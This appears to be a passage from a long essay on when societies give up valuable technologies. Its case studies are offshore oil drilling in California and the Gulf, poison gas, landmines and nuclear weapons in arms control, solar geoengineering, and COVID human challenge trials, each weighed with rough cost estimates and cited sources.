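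The loss would be much smaller than the price of that oil. If a barrel sells for $80 and costs $50 to find and produce, leaving it in the ground forgoes $30 of profit and taxes. On 100 million barrels a year, that is $3 billion, less than 0.1% of California's economy. The prices are invented and the volume is a guess about the geology, but even a loss several times as large would be modest for so large a state.

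### An eleven-year shutdown ends

A second Santa Barbara spill, in 2015, reduced oil production more than the 1969 spill did. A coastal pipeline broke that May and leaked more than 100,000 gallons. Exxon's platforms had no other practical way to send their oil to refineries, so they shut down, and output in the Pacific fell by two thirds in two years. If the region had kept producing at its 2014 rate, it would have yielded about 134 million more barrels by the end of 2024. The actual loss was probably smaller, since output from aging fields declines anyway.

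Sable Offshore, a Texas company, bought the platforms and pipeline in 2024 and restarted them in 2026 on the Trump administration's orders. California fought the restart in court. In June a state appeals court upheld an injunction against work on the pipeline (Green, 2026, *Appeals Court Upholds California Coastal Commission Injunction Against Sable*). In August a federal judge changed the settlement that had governed any restart and let the oil keep flowing (Farah, 2026, *Court allows Sable Offshore to keep carrying oil*). The ruling moved oversight of the pipeline from state to federal officials, though the judge fined Sable $1.4 million for violating the settlement (Velie, 2026, *Company can pump oil off Santa Barbara coast, judge rules*). By early August Sable was producing 42,000 barrels a day.

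The restart is better evidence of how fragile restraint is when a higher level of government can overrule the one that wants it than of the effect of high prices. High prices could have motivated the order. The EIA reports that American crude rose from an average of $65 a barrel in 2025 to $84 in the first eight months of 2026, and Industrial Info Resources' *Supply-Side Concerns Follow Lackluster Gulf Lease Sale* attributes worries about supply in 2026 to war in the Middle East. But 42,000 barrels a day is about 0.3% of American production, too little to affect the price much.

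The administration proposed its wider plan before the price increase. In November 2025, while oil was fairly cheap, it called for up to 34 offshore lease sales, including six off the Pacific coast, according to S&P Global. In January 2026 the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM), the Interior agency that sells offshore leases, asked companies which areas off Southern California interested them. It announced a tentative date of 2027 for the first sale. The November proposal was the second of five steps toward a final plan, according to the law firm Liskow's *DOI Issues Draft Proposed 2026-2031 National Outer Continental Shelf Oil and Gas*. California officials were still waiting for the next version in August.

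Companies may not want the leases. Patteson (2026) reports in *Third Trump Gulf of America offshore oil and gas lease auction* that a Gulf sale that month drew 69 bids from 12 companies, covering less than 1% of the acreage offered. (The federal government has called the Gulf of Mexico the Gulf of America since 2025.) A new field off California would also need pipelines to shore, and the state passed laws in 2018 to keep them off its land.

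### Why the two coasts differed

California could refuse to drill offshore because tankers brought oil from elsewhere. By 2023 foreign countries supplied about three-fifths of the crude that its refineries used, and Alaska supplied some of the rest. The offshore bans never forced the state to use less gasoline. But other regions had to accept the risk of spills, so one region's restraint depended on others continuing to drill, much as Italy relied on French reactors.

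The Gulf produced too much oil for the country to replace so easily. It supplied more than a quarter of American crude in 2010 and nearly 2% of the world's oil, while California's federal waters supplied less than 0.1% of the world's. At the same hypothetical profit of $30 a barrel, closing the Gulf completely would have cost about $17 billion a year, around 0.1% of national income. It would also have raised the world oil price. The country was importing about 9 million barrels a day, so each increase of $10 per barrel would have cost it another $33 billion a year.

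No one in the government proposed shutting down all oil production in the Gulf, and the 2010 halt left existing wells running. A permanent ban on new wells would have ended production gradually, giving the country time to find other supplies. It did find them, as drillers learned to extract oil from shale. By 2025 the Gulf's share of American crude had fallen to about 13%, according to the EIA's *Gulf of America oil and natural gas production expected to remain stable* (2025). Restraint in the Gulf did not become more popular as shale output grew, so the availability of substitutes was not all that mattered.

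Louisiana is a bigger problem for the claim about substitutes. Motorists there could have used imported oil just as Californians did, but imports would not have replaced the wages of the many rig workers, welders and boat crews on its coast. In its *Gulf of Mexico Energy Factsheet* (2024), the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main lobby, says Gulf oil and gas support 412,000 jobs and bring in $364 million for state and local governments. The job count is probably generous, since "supported" jobs usually include those at suppliers and at shops where oil workers spend their pay. Louisiana also receives a share of the federal revenue from many Gulf leases under a 2006 law that gives California nothing. Mary Landrieu, a Democratic senator from Louisiana, blocked the president's choice for budget director over her own party's halt to drilling.

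Around Santa Barbara and Monterey, far more people make money from visitors, fishing and expensive coastal property than from oil, and a spill could ruin all three. Business leaders joined local officials who gathered in August 2026 to oppose new leases, according to Monterey County NOW's *Panetta, local officials prepare for next round of offshore oil and gas*.

Florida helps to separate local income from access to substitutes as explanations for which coasts refused drilling. It lies on the same Gulf as Louisiana and can import oil just as easily, but its coast depends on tourism. Congress closed most of the waters off Florida's Gulf coast to leasing in 2006, and in 2020 President Trump, who generally favors drilling, extended the closure to 2032. The 2025 plan also left out a large part of the eastern Gulf, according to BOEM's *11th National Oil and Gas Leasing Program Development*. Party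 politics may have helped Florida, whose Republican leaders had influence with the president. Still, the contrast with Louisiana suggests that local income is the better explanation. The people who press hardest for or against a ban are those whose own income depends on it, which is a form of capture of value.

Restraint also changes how many people have a stake in drilling. Santa Barbara had an oil industry long before 1969, but after decades with few new projects, not many voters there depend on it. In the Gulf, each new platform has added workers and suppliers with a reason to oppose another halt to drilling.

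### The safety rules that followed

The rules that replaced the 2010 halt on deepwater drilling restrict only how companies drill, and they have lasted much longer than the halt did. The most important is the well control rule, which the Interior Department issued in April 2016. It set standards for blowout preventers, the stacks of heavy valves on top of a well that are supposed to seal it in an emergency. The one beneath Deepwater Horizon had failed. The rule also required better well design and real-time monitoring of wells, according to Harvard Law School's EELP tracker, *BSEE Blowout Preventer and Well Control Rule*.

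The government expected the rule to cost about $890 million over ten years, or about 15 cents a barrel at the Gulf's 2016 output. The industry predicted a far higher cost. A company that would have lost a whole project under a ban could pay 15 cents a barrel and keep drilling.

Even so, the rule has changed with almost every administration. Trump's first administration loosened it in May 2019, after regulators had reportedly granted 1,700 waivers. Biden's tightened it again in August 2023, and in February 2026 Trump's second administration proposed to loosen parts of it. Companies would have 120 days instead of 90 to start investigating a failed blowout preventer, and they would have to show the qualifications of their outside inspectors only if regulators asked. The party in power explains the changes better than the price of oil, which was lower when the rule was loosened in 2019 than when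 it was tightened in 2023. The changes have also been fairly small. When Biden's officials proposed their revision in 2022, they acknowledged that many of the protections in the 2019 version were sound.

Other reforms have not lasted as well. After the spill, the government split seabed leasing and safety enforcement between two agencies, so that officials eager to sell leases would not also police drilling. The Interior Department merged the agencies again in July 2026 (Stevenson, 2026, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*). The next month it proposed easing safety requirements for Arctic drilling (Anchondo, 2026, *Interior moves to ease Obama-era Arctic drilling requirements*).

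The regulations on how companies must prepare for a spill date from 1997, and the safety agency began trying to update them soon after its creation in 2011. *Offshore Oil and Gas*, a report by Congress's watchdog agency, the GAO, found that the agency's proposal to add the lessons of Deepwater Horizon was still stalled within the Interior Department in May 2026. Inspectors had also met their target for the most valuable unannounced spill drills only once in seven years.

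## Weapons: gas, landmines and nuclear arms

A country that gives up a weapon may later face an enemy that kept it, whereas California could stop drilling for oil without any such danger. The risk of giving up a weapon therefore depends partly on what other countries do. Despite this risk, governments have given up poison gas and landmines by treaty, and most of those able to build nuclear weapons have never built them.

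### How an opponent changes the cost

The military value of a weapon is the advantage it gives over the best alternative when an opponent may have it too. Suppose two hostile countries can each build a new weapon at a cost of 2. If only one has it, that country gains 10 and the other loses 6. If both have it, the advantages cancel out and each has merely spent the money. With these invented numbers, the results for one of the countries are:

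| | Opponent holds back | Opponent builds |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | −6 |
| Build | 8 | −2 |

Building improves a country's position by 4 if its opponent builds and by 8 if its opponent holds back. Yet both countries are better off if neither builds than if both do. A joint ban would save them money, but each would be tempted to break it.

In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe based a general theory, which he calls military-economic adaptationism, on this kind of competition. He argues that societies that adopt advantageous technologies grow richer and stronger, and that the others copy them, fall behind or lose wars to them, even if nobody wants that result. He attaches conditions that Barnett and colleagues mostly leave out. The technology must give a real advantage, and competition must be strong enough to harm those who refuse it. Competition may also determine what most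 of the world does over centuries and still leave a single country considerable choice for decades.

Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns is a well-known example of weak competition. From the 17th century, the government tightly controlled gunmaking, and firearms technology changed little for about two hundred years. Historians dispute how far the Japanese gave up guns, since many farmers kept them. Few foreign enemies threatened the country until American warships arrived in 1853, after which Japan modernized its forces within a generation.

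### What arms control has needed

Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth reviewed the history of attempts to limit weapons in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), from ancient rules against poisoned arrows to modern treaties. They conclude that governments are more likely to want a ban when a weapon seems horrible and has little military value. Whether a ban works depends on practical matters, such as how clearly it defines what is banned, whether countries can check each other's compliance and how many of them have to agree. They apply the same tests to military uses of AI.

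Some of the failures are easy to explain this way. The Catholic Church condemned the use of crossbows against Christians in 1139, but rulers kept buying crossbows because they could pierce armor and took little training to use. In the 1930s the naval powers agreed that submarines must not sink merchant ships before getting the crews to safety. A submarine that surfaced to comply gave up its main protection, and both sides abandoned the rule in the Second World War.

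The ban on blinding lasers has been more successful. Governments agreed to it in 1995, before anyone had used such weapons in battle. Sandberg points out that militaries have since developed lasers that dazzle people or blind sensors, which may partly circumvent the ban. These lasers are also a substitute for the banned ones, so armies gave up little by accepting the ban.

It is hard to measure how "horrible" or "useful" a weapon is without being influenced by whether armies gave it up. Drago's objection to technological determinism applies here too, because once people know that armies abandoned a weapon, they are tempted to decide it had little value. The practical conditions are easier to check in advance. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), which draws on earlier work by Scharre, adds that no outside authority can force states to obey an arms agreement. States generally rely on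 reciprocity, which requires knowing what the other side is doing.

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that inspections can endanger the country that lets the inspectors in. An inspector who checks a military base for forbidden missiles also learns how to attack the base. An agreement must allow enough inspection to expose cheating, but not so much that the other side would rather use what it has learned to attack than keep the agreement.

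Their model has two states, one that might arm in secret and one that watches it. Leaving out a discount for the future, the first state will keep its promise only if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] · S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds, τ is the chance that the watching state detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded, and k is the cost of trying. G is what the cheater gains from success, compared with being caught and punished. S is what the two sides together save by avoiding an arms race or war, which is the most the watching state can offer as a reward for compliance. If λ is 0.1, k is 1 and S is 5, the watching state has to detect at least a third of attempts when G is 30, and at least 78% when G is 50.

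A more tempting weapon thus requires closer monitoring. In the model, the two states can reach an agreement however great the advantage from cheating, unless adequate monitoring would reveal too many other secrets. This contradicts Barnett and colleagues, who expect restraint to fail whenever a technology offers a quick and overwhelming advantage.

Iraq, one of the study's main examples, had suspended its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programs by 1996, but it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured the United States, which invaded in 2003. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses, while France would not accept broad limits without inspections. The great powers did limit battleships, which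 were large enough for spies to count.

Some of this evidence may exaggerate the problem, because governments that do not want an agreement can use fear of spying as an excuse. The kinds of arms that rivals chose to limit provide stronger evidence. Coe and Vaynman found that most Cold War agreements covered weapons that each superpower could monitor without the other's help.

### Poison gas

On April 22, 1915, German troops near Ypres in Belgium opened thousands of cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry the gas over the French lines. Soldiers fled along several miles of the front, but the Germans had too few reserves nearby to take full advantage. Within months both sides had gas and gas masks. Gas injured more than a million people in the First World War and killed about 90,000, roughly 1% of the military dead. About 2% of American gas casualties died, compared with about a quarter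 of those wounded by other weapons.

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of gas in war but let countries keep making and storing it. Many reserved the right to retaliate, so in effect they promised only not to use it first. Italy gassed Ethiopians in 1935 and 1936, and Japan used gas in China. But in the Second World War, Germany, Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union did not use gas against each other in battle, though all had large stocks.

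In *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997), the political scientist Richard Price argues that countries held back from using gas partly because of a taboo, not only because they feared retaliation or doubted its usefulness. People had long seen poison as a dishonorable way to kill. In 1899 many governments renounced shells designed to spread poison gas, before anyone had an effective one, and later "civilized" nations were not supposed to use gas on each other. This history helps explain why people found gas worse than artillery, which killed far more soldiers.

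The historian Bret Devereaux gives a less flattering explanation in a 2020 essay, *Why Don't We Use Chemical Weapons Anymore?* Modern armies spread out, take cover and keep moving, and their soldiers have masks and suits. Gas does little against such an opponent, slows the attacker's own troops and depends on the weather, so the same weight of explosives is usually more effective. On this account, the strongest armies gave up almost nothing because explosives were an excellent substitute. Gas remained useful to weaker or less mobile armies fighting people without protection.

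The victims of gas since 1925 fit Devereaux's account fairly well. Iraq used it in the 1980s against Iranian troops, many of them poorly protected, and killed thousands of Kurds with it in the town of Halabja in 1988. Syria's government used it against rebel-held neighborhoods. Few of these victims could have responded with gas, which also fits the idea that fear of retaliation protected the great powers from each other. In 1944 Winston Churchill told his military chiefs that moral objections to gas were absurd and asked them to study using it on Germany. They advised against it for practical reasons, including the risk of German retaliation.

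The war in the Pacific supports Price better. Japanese soldiers on Iwo Jima fought from caves and tunnels, where gas could have been very effective, and by 1945 Japan had little ability to retaliate against the United States. American officers had considered gassing the island, but by most accounts President Roosevelt refused, and nearly 7,000 Americans died taking it. The taboo probably mattered most in exceptional cases like this one. Gas usually had little military value, which made the ban easy to keep.

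In the 1990s governments went further and agreed to give up the stocks themselves. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, bans making and possessing chemical weapons and requires inspections. Apart from nuclear agreements, only one other major arms treaty since the Second World War required verification, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). Many of the ingredients also have peaceful uses, so governments face the difficulty that Vaynman and Volpe describe in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) of limiting a military technology without losing its valuable civilian uses. The convention therefore lets industry keep using dangerous chemicals for peaceful purposes but requires many plants to report on them and admit inspectors. In July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of the stocks that members had declared.

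Some members have also cheated. Syria joined the convention in 2013, under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. Its government kept some of its weapons and used sarin again in 2017. In July 2025 the German and Dutch intelligence services reported that Russian troops in Ukraine were regularly using tear gas and chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War. The gas drove soldiers from their trenches into the open, where drones and artillery could hit them. Russia denies breaking the convention.

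Russia's reported use of gas in Ukraine suggests that gas can still be useful to well-equipped armies. Gas became more useful as a supplement to drones after the front hardened into trenches much like those of 1915. The reported agents are far less deadly than Cold War nerve gases, so Russia appears to have loosened its restraint without abandoning it.

### Five countries take back landmines

The Ottawa Treaty bans anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on or touches them. It allows anti-vehicle mines, so a member country could still mine a road against tanks. In December 1997, 122 countries signed it. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) reports that 94 countries have since finished destroying their stocks, more than 55 million mines in all.

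The United States, China and Russia never joined the Mine Ban Treaty. The American government argued that it needed mines in Korea, but Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, mentions only one isolated American use since the 1990s, in Afghanistan in 2002. The United States, which had perhaps the best substitutes for mines, including air power and precise artillery, thus came close to following the treaty without signing it.

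After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, five landmine treaty members that border Russia reconsidered their membership. In March 2025, ministers of the Baltic states and Poland jointly announced that they wanted to leave because their security situation "has fundamentally deteriorated", as quoted in Semafor's *Poland and Baltic nations to quit landmine treaty over Russia threat* (2025). Finland followed, and Euromaidan Press' *Ban lifted* (2026) reports that Finnish officials also cited growing threats.

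| Country | Joined | Gave notice | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 2004 | June 27, 2025 | December 27, 2025 |
| Latvia | 2005 | June 27, 2025 | December 27, 2025 |
| Lithuania | 2003 | June 27, 2025 | December 27, 2025 |
| Finland | 2012 | July 10, 2025 | January 10, 2026 |
| Poland | 2012 | August 20, 2025 | February 20, 2026 |

Estonia's notice was the most specific about military value (United Nations, *Estonia*, 2025). The government assumed that mines, together with other weapons, could do a lot to slow an invading army and limit where it could go. Lithuania's foreign minister promised to defend the country by any effective military means (Interfax, *Baltic states notify UN about their withdrawal from Antipersonnel Mine Ban Convention*).

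The fighting in Ukraine gave them some reason to think so. ICDS (2026), an Estonian research institute, reports that Russia built more than 800 kilometers of trenches, obstacles and dense minefields before Ukraine's 2023 offensive, and that these defenses did much to stop it. But the Russian minefields included anti-vehicle mines, which the treaty permits, so the course of the offensive does not show how much anti-personnel mines add to what an army is already allowed to use.

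The governments may have come to value mines more only because war had become more likely. In an invented example, anti-personnel mines would save a country €20 billion in losses during an invasion. Doing without them then costs an expected €20 million a year if the annual chance of invasion is 0.1%, and €400 million if it is 2%, although the mines are no more effective. Russia had never joined the treaty, so its neighbors had always accepted a one-sided restraint, but the expected loss was small while they expected peace.

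The treaty's withdrawal rules also gave governments that thought they might someday need mines a reason to leave while they were still at peace. A member can normally withdraw six months after giving notice, but if it is at war when the six months end, it has to wait until the war is over. Ukraine, already at war, tried in July 2025 to suspend the treaty instead, and the other members replied that the treaty does not allow this. ICDS gives the wartime restriction on withdrawal as a reason for the timing of the five withdrawals.

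The harm from landmines had not fallen. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that mines killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020. By the test in the first section, new evidence about the danger cannot explain why the restraint ended, so this is one of the clearest cases of restraint ending because keeping it came to seem a greater sacrifice.

Perceived threat is only part of the explanation. Norway also borders Russia but stayed in the treaty, which diplomats finished negotiating in Oslo. The United States faces no risk of a Russian land invasion, yet in December 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a policy that would let American commanders use mines more widely, according to Abramson.

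Rebuilding the stocks is cheap but will take time. According to Demokraatti's *Puolustusvoimat* (2026), Finland's armed forces want to buy a million mines from Finnish companies for about €100 million, or about €100 each, with production starting in 2028. That is less than three years after Finland left the treaty. Most countries would need far longer to return to nuclear power after a long ban.

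### Allies in place of nuclear weapons

In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Only nine have them today. Several others, including Japan, Germany and South Korea, have the industry and scientists to build them, so the difficulty of refining uranium and plutonium cannot explain why they have not. Most have promised in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty not to build the weapons, but Sandberg thinks political pressure has done more than legal restrictions to stop the weapons from spreading.

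Many of the countries that chose not to build nuclear weapons have a substitute in a nuclear-armed ally's promise to defend them. The promise costs far less than an arsenal, but it works only if both the protected country and its enemy believe it. In the 1950s and 1960s French leaders doubted that an American president would risk New York to save Paris, and France tested its first bomb in 1960 despite being in NATO. Britain, also a NATO member, had tested one in 1952.

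Philipp Bleek and Eric Lorber's *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation* (2014) compared how often countries with and without security guarantees explored, pursued or acquired nuclear weapons, using data for each country in each year. After adjusting for other influences, it found that countries with a guarantee were less likely to take these steps. Dan Reiter's *Security Commitments and Nuclear Proliferation* (2014) separated different kinds of promises and found the clearest effect where the ally had stationed nuclear weapons on the protected country's soil, presumably because weapons already in place are more convincing than a written promise.

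Few countries have ever tried to build a bomb, so a few cases can change the results of both studies. Nuclear powers also choose whom to protect. The statistics will understate the effect of a guarantee if these powers mostly protect countries in danger, which have the most reason to want a bomb, and overstate it if they avoid countries that seem determined to build one.

South Korea's history also complicates the claim about substitutes, because its alliance with the United States was both a substitute for the bomb and something the United States could take away. The United States announced in 1970 that it would withdraw about 20,000 of its troops, and President Park Chung-hee soon started a secret nuclear weapons program. The timing fits the claim well. But American officials then threatened to reconsider the alliance unless South Korea gave up buying a French plant for extracting plutonium,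 and South Korea canceled the purchase in 1976.

Some countries have given up nuclear weapons, or programs to build them, without a formal security guarantee. Neutral Sweden dropped its program in the 1960s, and South Africa dismantled six finished bombs around 1990, as the Cold War and the fighting on its borders were ending. South Africa had lost most of its reason to want the weapons, so it no longer needed a substitute.

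By 2025 South Koreans were again unsure how far they could rely on the United States. Polls that year found about three-quarters of them wanted their country to have its own nuclear weapons. In its January 2026 defense strategy, the Trump administration wrote that South Korea could take the main responsibility for deterring North Korea, with more limited American help. President Lee Jae-myung, who took office in June 2025, opposes building a bomb. South Korea gets about 30% of its electricity from reactors that run on imported uranium, and its suppliers would probably stop selling to it if it built one. A weapons program would therefore have a large economic cost, which many poll questions don't mention.

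Lee's government instead won American support for nuclear-powered submarines and, in November 2025, for a process leading to civilian uranium enrichment. Enrichment would make South Korea's reactors less dependent on foreign fuel. It would also shorten the time the country would need to build a bomb, without committing any government to building one.

European governments responded to similar doubts by looking for a second guarantee. In March 2025 President Emmanuel Macron offered to discuss how French nuclear weapons could protect other European countries, and Prime Minister Donald Tusk told the Polish parliament that Poland should look at options involving nuclear weapons. In July 2025 France and Britain agreed to coordinate their nuclear forces. In March 2026 Macron announced that France would add warheads and give allies a larger role in its nuclear exercises. But the French president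 alone would decide whether to use the weapons, and France elects a new president in 2027.

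## Geoengineering and human challenge trials: valuable and still unused

Solar geoengineering and human challenge trials, in which doctors deliberately infect volunteers, are the strongest counterexamples to the claim about substitutes. By some estimates each could be worth trillions of dollars, and the alternatives are slower or cost far more, yet people have mostly gone without them. Scientists and governments held back from geoengineering before anyone had tried it. Restraint on challenge trials has roots in past scandals, but unlike the German nuclear exit, neither case is a reaction to a single disaster.

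### A cheap way to cool the planet

When Mount Pinatubo erupted in the Philippines in 1991, it threw millions of tons of sulfur dioxide into the stratosphere. The gas formed tiny droplets that reflected sunlight, and the world cooled by 0.2 to 0.6°C in the following year, according to *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer* (Poulin, 2026). Stratospheric aerosol injection would imitate this with high-flying aircraft. The particles fall out within a few years, so the planes would have to keep spraying to maintain the cooling. If they stopped suddenly while greenhouse gas levels were still high, the warming that the particles had offset would arrive very quickly.

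In a 2023 case study, AI Impacts estimates that geoengineering would directly cost $1 to $10 billion a year and produce benefits of $1 to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. Moving away from fossil fuels fast enough would prevent the same climate damage but cost much more. If these figures are right, not using geoengineering is extremely expensive.

The cost figure is fairly reliable, and some estimates are lower still. The benefit figure is much less certain. It equals most of the expected global cost of climate change, so it is right only if the spraying would prevent most of the harm. But the spraying would not stop carbon dioxide from acidifying the oceans, and Poulin cites climate models in which it holds temperatures steady but reduces rainfall. The benefit is also decades away.

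A rough calculation shows how much the value of spraying depends on its risks. Poulin quotes an estimate that unchecked climate change will cost $3.1 trillion a year by 2050. If spraying prevented a third of that, it would be worth about $1 trillion a year. AI Impacts allows up to $100 billion a year for side effects such as weaker solar power and perhaps slower crop growth, which leaves roughly $900 billion. A one-in-ten chance of a failed monsoon or a war that cost $9 trillion a year would cancel that benefit. A one-in-a-thousand chance would reduce it by only about 1%, and nobody knows which probability is closer to the truth.

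### Restraint on research

Research could narrow that uncertainty, but for decades scientists discouraged it. Before 2006 they published only one or two papers on geoengineering a year. In 2006 Paul Crutzen, who had shared a Nobel Prize with Molina and Rowland for work on the ozone layer, published an article that took the idea seriously. Many of his colleagues had tried to stop the article. The head of the National Academy of Sciences wrote that they objected "for various and sincere reasons that are not wholly scientific", according to the magazine VQR. By 2009 scientists were publishing more than 50 papers a year.

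Outdoor experiments proved harder. In 2012 a British team dropped a plan to spray water through a long hose held up by a balloon, partly because some of those involved had applied for a patent. In 2015 Harvard researchers began planning SCoPEx, a balloon experiment to release at most about two kilograms of chalk dust and watch how it spread. Their first test flight, over Sweden, would have released nothing, but Indigenous and environmental groups organized against it and the flight never took place. Harvard abandoned the project in 2024. That May the city council of Alameda, California, voted unanimously to halt a marine cloud brightening test that it had learned about from *The New York Times*. In marine cloud brightening, researchers spray sea salt to make low clouds more reflective.

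Rick Korzekwa argues in AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* that geoengineering's safety is unproven, a common objection to it, because opponents have blocked even small experiments. He isn't surprised that no country has begun spraying, since the costs of warming are not yet very high. But he thinks this can't explain the lack of research, which is the better argument for treating geoengineering as a case of real restraint. Even a small chance of a benefit worth $1 trillion a year would justify spending a few million dollars on experiments.

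Australia is an exception. Since 2016 researchers there have tested cloud brightening over the Great Barrier Reef, mostly with government money. Australia would receive most of the benefit of a healthier reef, whereas the benefit of a cooler planet would be spread across many countries. But the effects are also largely confined to Australian waters, so foreigners have had less reason to object.

### What has changed by 2026

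Restraint on geoengineering research is now weakening. A few years ago, hundreds of researchers signed an appeal to end public funding for the field. Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) describes a summit on intervening in the climate that drew more than 250 people to Reykjavik in October 2026. Organizers said they held it because the outlook for warming is getting worse. In the model from the first section, C is growing, and restraint on discussing geoengineering has ended while restraint on using it remains.

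Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending £56.8 million (about $78 million) on geoengineering, including five outdoor experiments. The only one in the stratosphere will expose milligrams of mineral dust to the air there, and ARIA says the researchers will recover all of it. Another team has begun pumping seawater onto Arctic ice in Canada to thicken it, according to the newsletter *Monthly Solar Geoengineering Updates (January'2026)* (2026).

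Private companies have been less cautious. Make Sunsets, an American start-up that sells "cooling credits", began launching balloons of sulfur dioxide from Mexico in 2022 without asking for permission. The Mexican government responded by announcing a ban, and the company moved to the United States. It told regulators in 2025 that it had released about 0.1 tons in all, which is far too little to affect the climate but about fifty times as much material as SCoPEx would have released. Opposition has not stopped the company, although it stopped the university researchers, who had asked for permission.

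Stardust Solutions, an Israeli-American company, has raised $75 million, nearly as much as Britain's whole program. *A closely guarded plan to cool Earth is revealed* (Hiar, 2026) reports that the company is seeking patents on reflective silica particles and hopes governments will pay it to spray them. According to SRM360's *Outdoor Experiments*, Stardust has apparently run some outdoor tests, but the company has not disclosed what they were.

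American state legislators have introduced 133 bills since 2023 to ban geoengineering, weather modification or both (Hester and Segall, *The Case Against Blanket Bans*, 2026). Tennessee enacted a ban in 2024, and Florida and Louisiana followed in 2025. Some supporters believe that the white trails behind airplanes are secret chemicals. The bans gave up very little, because nobody was doing geoengineering in those states. Five other states that considered bans run cloud-seeding programs to bring rain or prevent hail, which a broad ban might have stopped. None of the five had enacted a ban by July 2026. This supports the claim about substitutes only weakly, because most states without such programs rejected bans too. In October, an Alaskan borough surprised by a cloud-seeding test chose to require permits instead of enacting a ban (Federation of American Scientists, *Climate Permitting Works*,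 2026).

No government has started large-scale spraying, but some experts doubt that this restraint will last. In *Geoengineering*, the economist Gernot Wagner argues that the technology will eventually be used because it is so cheap that one country could decide to pay for it alone. Lazard (2026), in *Planetary Power*, thinks states and companies increasingly seem to want a strategic advantage from it. In three crisis exercises funded by ARIA, 35 academics, policy experts and others played governments and other parties negotiating over aerosol injection. ARIA's *Who decides?* (2026) reports that no group agreed on any rules and that rivalry between states drove the talks more than the climate did, though role-playing is weak evidence about real governments. A Harvard researcher, however, concluded that rogue actors are unlikely to seize control of the Earth's temperature (Salata Institute,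 *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?*, 2026).

### Infecting volunteers

In an ordinary vaccine trial, researchers vaccinate half of a large group and wait for enough people to fall ill. Pfizer's COVID trial enrolled about 43,000 people and counted 170 cases. In a challenge trial, researchers deliberately expose every volunteer to the virus. Suppose they vaccinate 40 of 80 volunteers, then give all 80 a dose that infects half of unprotected people. About 20 of the unvaccinated volunteers will be infected. If the vaccine prevents 95% of infections, about one of the vaccinated volunteers will be infected, and the researchers will have a clear answer within weeks.

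Korzekwa estimates that challenge trials might have brought COVID vaccines forward by more than a month. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* puts the loss from not using challenge trials at 100,000 to 1 million lives and $1 to $10 trillion. The low end is easy to reproduce. Countries together were reporting more than 10,000 COVID deaths a day in early 2021. If vaccines eventually prevented half of deaths at that rate, having the whole rollout a month earlier would have saved about 150,000 lives. At the $7.9 million per death that Jarvis and colleagues used for Germany, those lives alone are worth $1.2 trillion.

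But moving the whole rollout forward would have required factories to produce doses a month earlier too, and in early 2021 doses were scarce almost everywhere. Researchers would also have needed months to prepare a safe dose of the virus. Regulators would still have wanted data from thousands of other people, because a trial on 80 healthy young people provides little evidence of how well a vaccine protects the old, and none about rare side effects. And the ordinary trial was an unusually good substitute in 2020, because COVID was spreading so fast that volunteers soon caught it on their own. The true loss could easily have been a small fraction of the AI Impacts estimate, though even a tenth of the low end would be 10,000 lives.

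British researchers ran the first COVID challenge study in early 2021, after regulators had approved several vaccines. The researchers infected unvaccinated volunteers to find a suitable dose of the virus and did not test a vaccine.

### Tuskegee and the review boards

Challenge trials came late mainly because of ethical rules that grew out of earlier abuses. From 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service observed about 400 Black men with syphilis around Tuskegee, Alabama. It did not tell them they had syphilis, and it kept them from getting penicillin after the drug became the standard cure in the 1940s. A newspaper exposé ended the study. Congress responded with the National Research Act of 1974, which led to today's institutional review boards, the committees that must approve research on people.

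Tuskegee was not a challenge trial, since the doctors did not infect the men. But other American researchers deliberately gave syphilis to prisoners and psychiatric patients in Guatemala in the 1940s, and hepatitis to children at the Willowbrook institution in New York from the 1950s. The subjects of these studies had not freely agreed to take part, whereas tens of thousands of people volunteered for COVID challenge trials by signing up with a campaign group. Korzekwa notes that opponents of challenge trials still often cite Tuskegee, but he is unsure whether such memories cause the opposition or just give opponents a vivid example.

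The rules never banned challenge trials. Researchers ran at least 60 of them between 1970 and 2018, covering 25 kinds of infection, and American regulators approved a cholera vaccine in 2016 largely because of the results of one. *Human Challenge Trial of a Nucleoside-Modified Messenger Ribonucleic Acid Influenza Vaccine* (Lindert, Mann and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of a new type of flu shot. Review boards tend to accept such trials when the disease is mild or doctors can reliably cure it, and in 2020 doctors had no reliable cure for COVID. The exemptions for challenge trials therefore depended on the danger to the volunteers, whereas those for CFCs and methyl bromide depended on whether users had a substitute.

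The danger was small, however. By 2020 estimates, an infected person in their twenties had about a 1 in 10,000 risk of dying, so the chance that any of 80 volunteers would die was less than 1%.

### Who would have gained

Korzekwa's main doubt about both cases is whether anyone was really tempted. The value was spread so widely that perhaps no decision-maker stood to gain much. AI Impacts works this out for geoengineering:

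| Who might pay for it | What they would gain | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| All countries together | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | They would have to agree |
| A large country | About $10 billion a year, net | Nobody has shown that the risks are small |
| A coastal city | Less flooding | Levees cost the same or less |
| An oil company | Continued demand for oil | A backlash could cost it customers |

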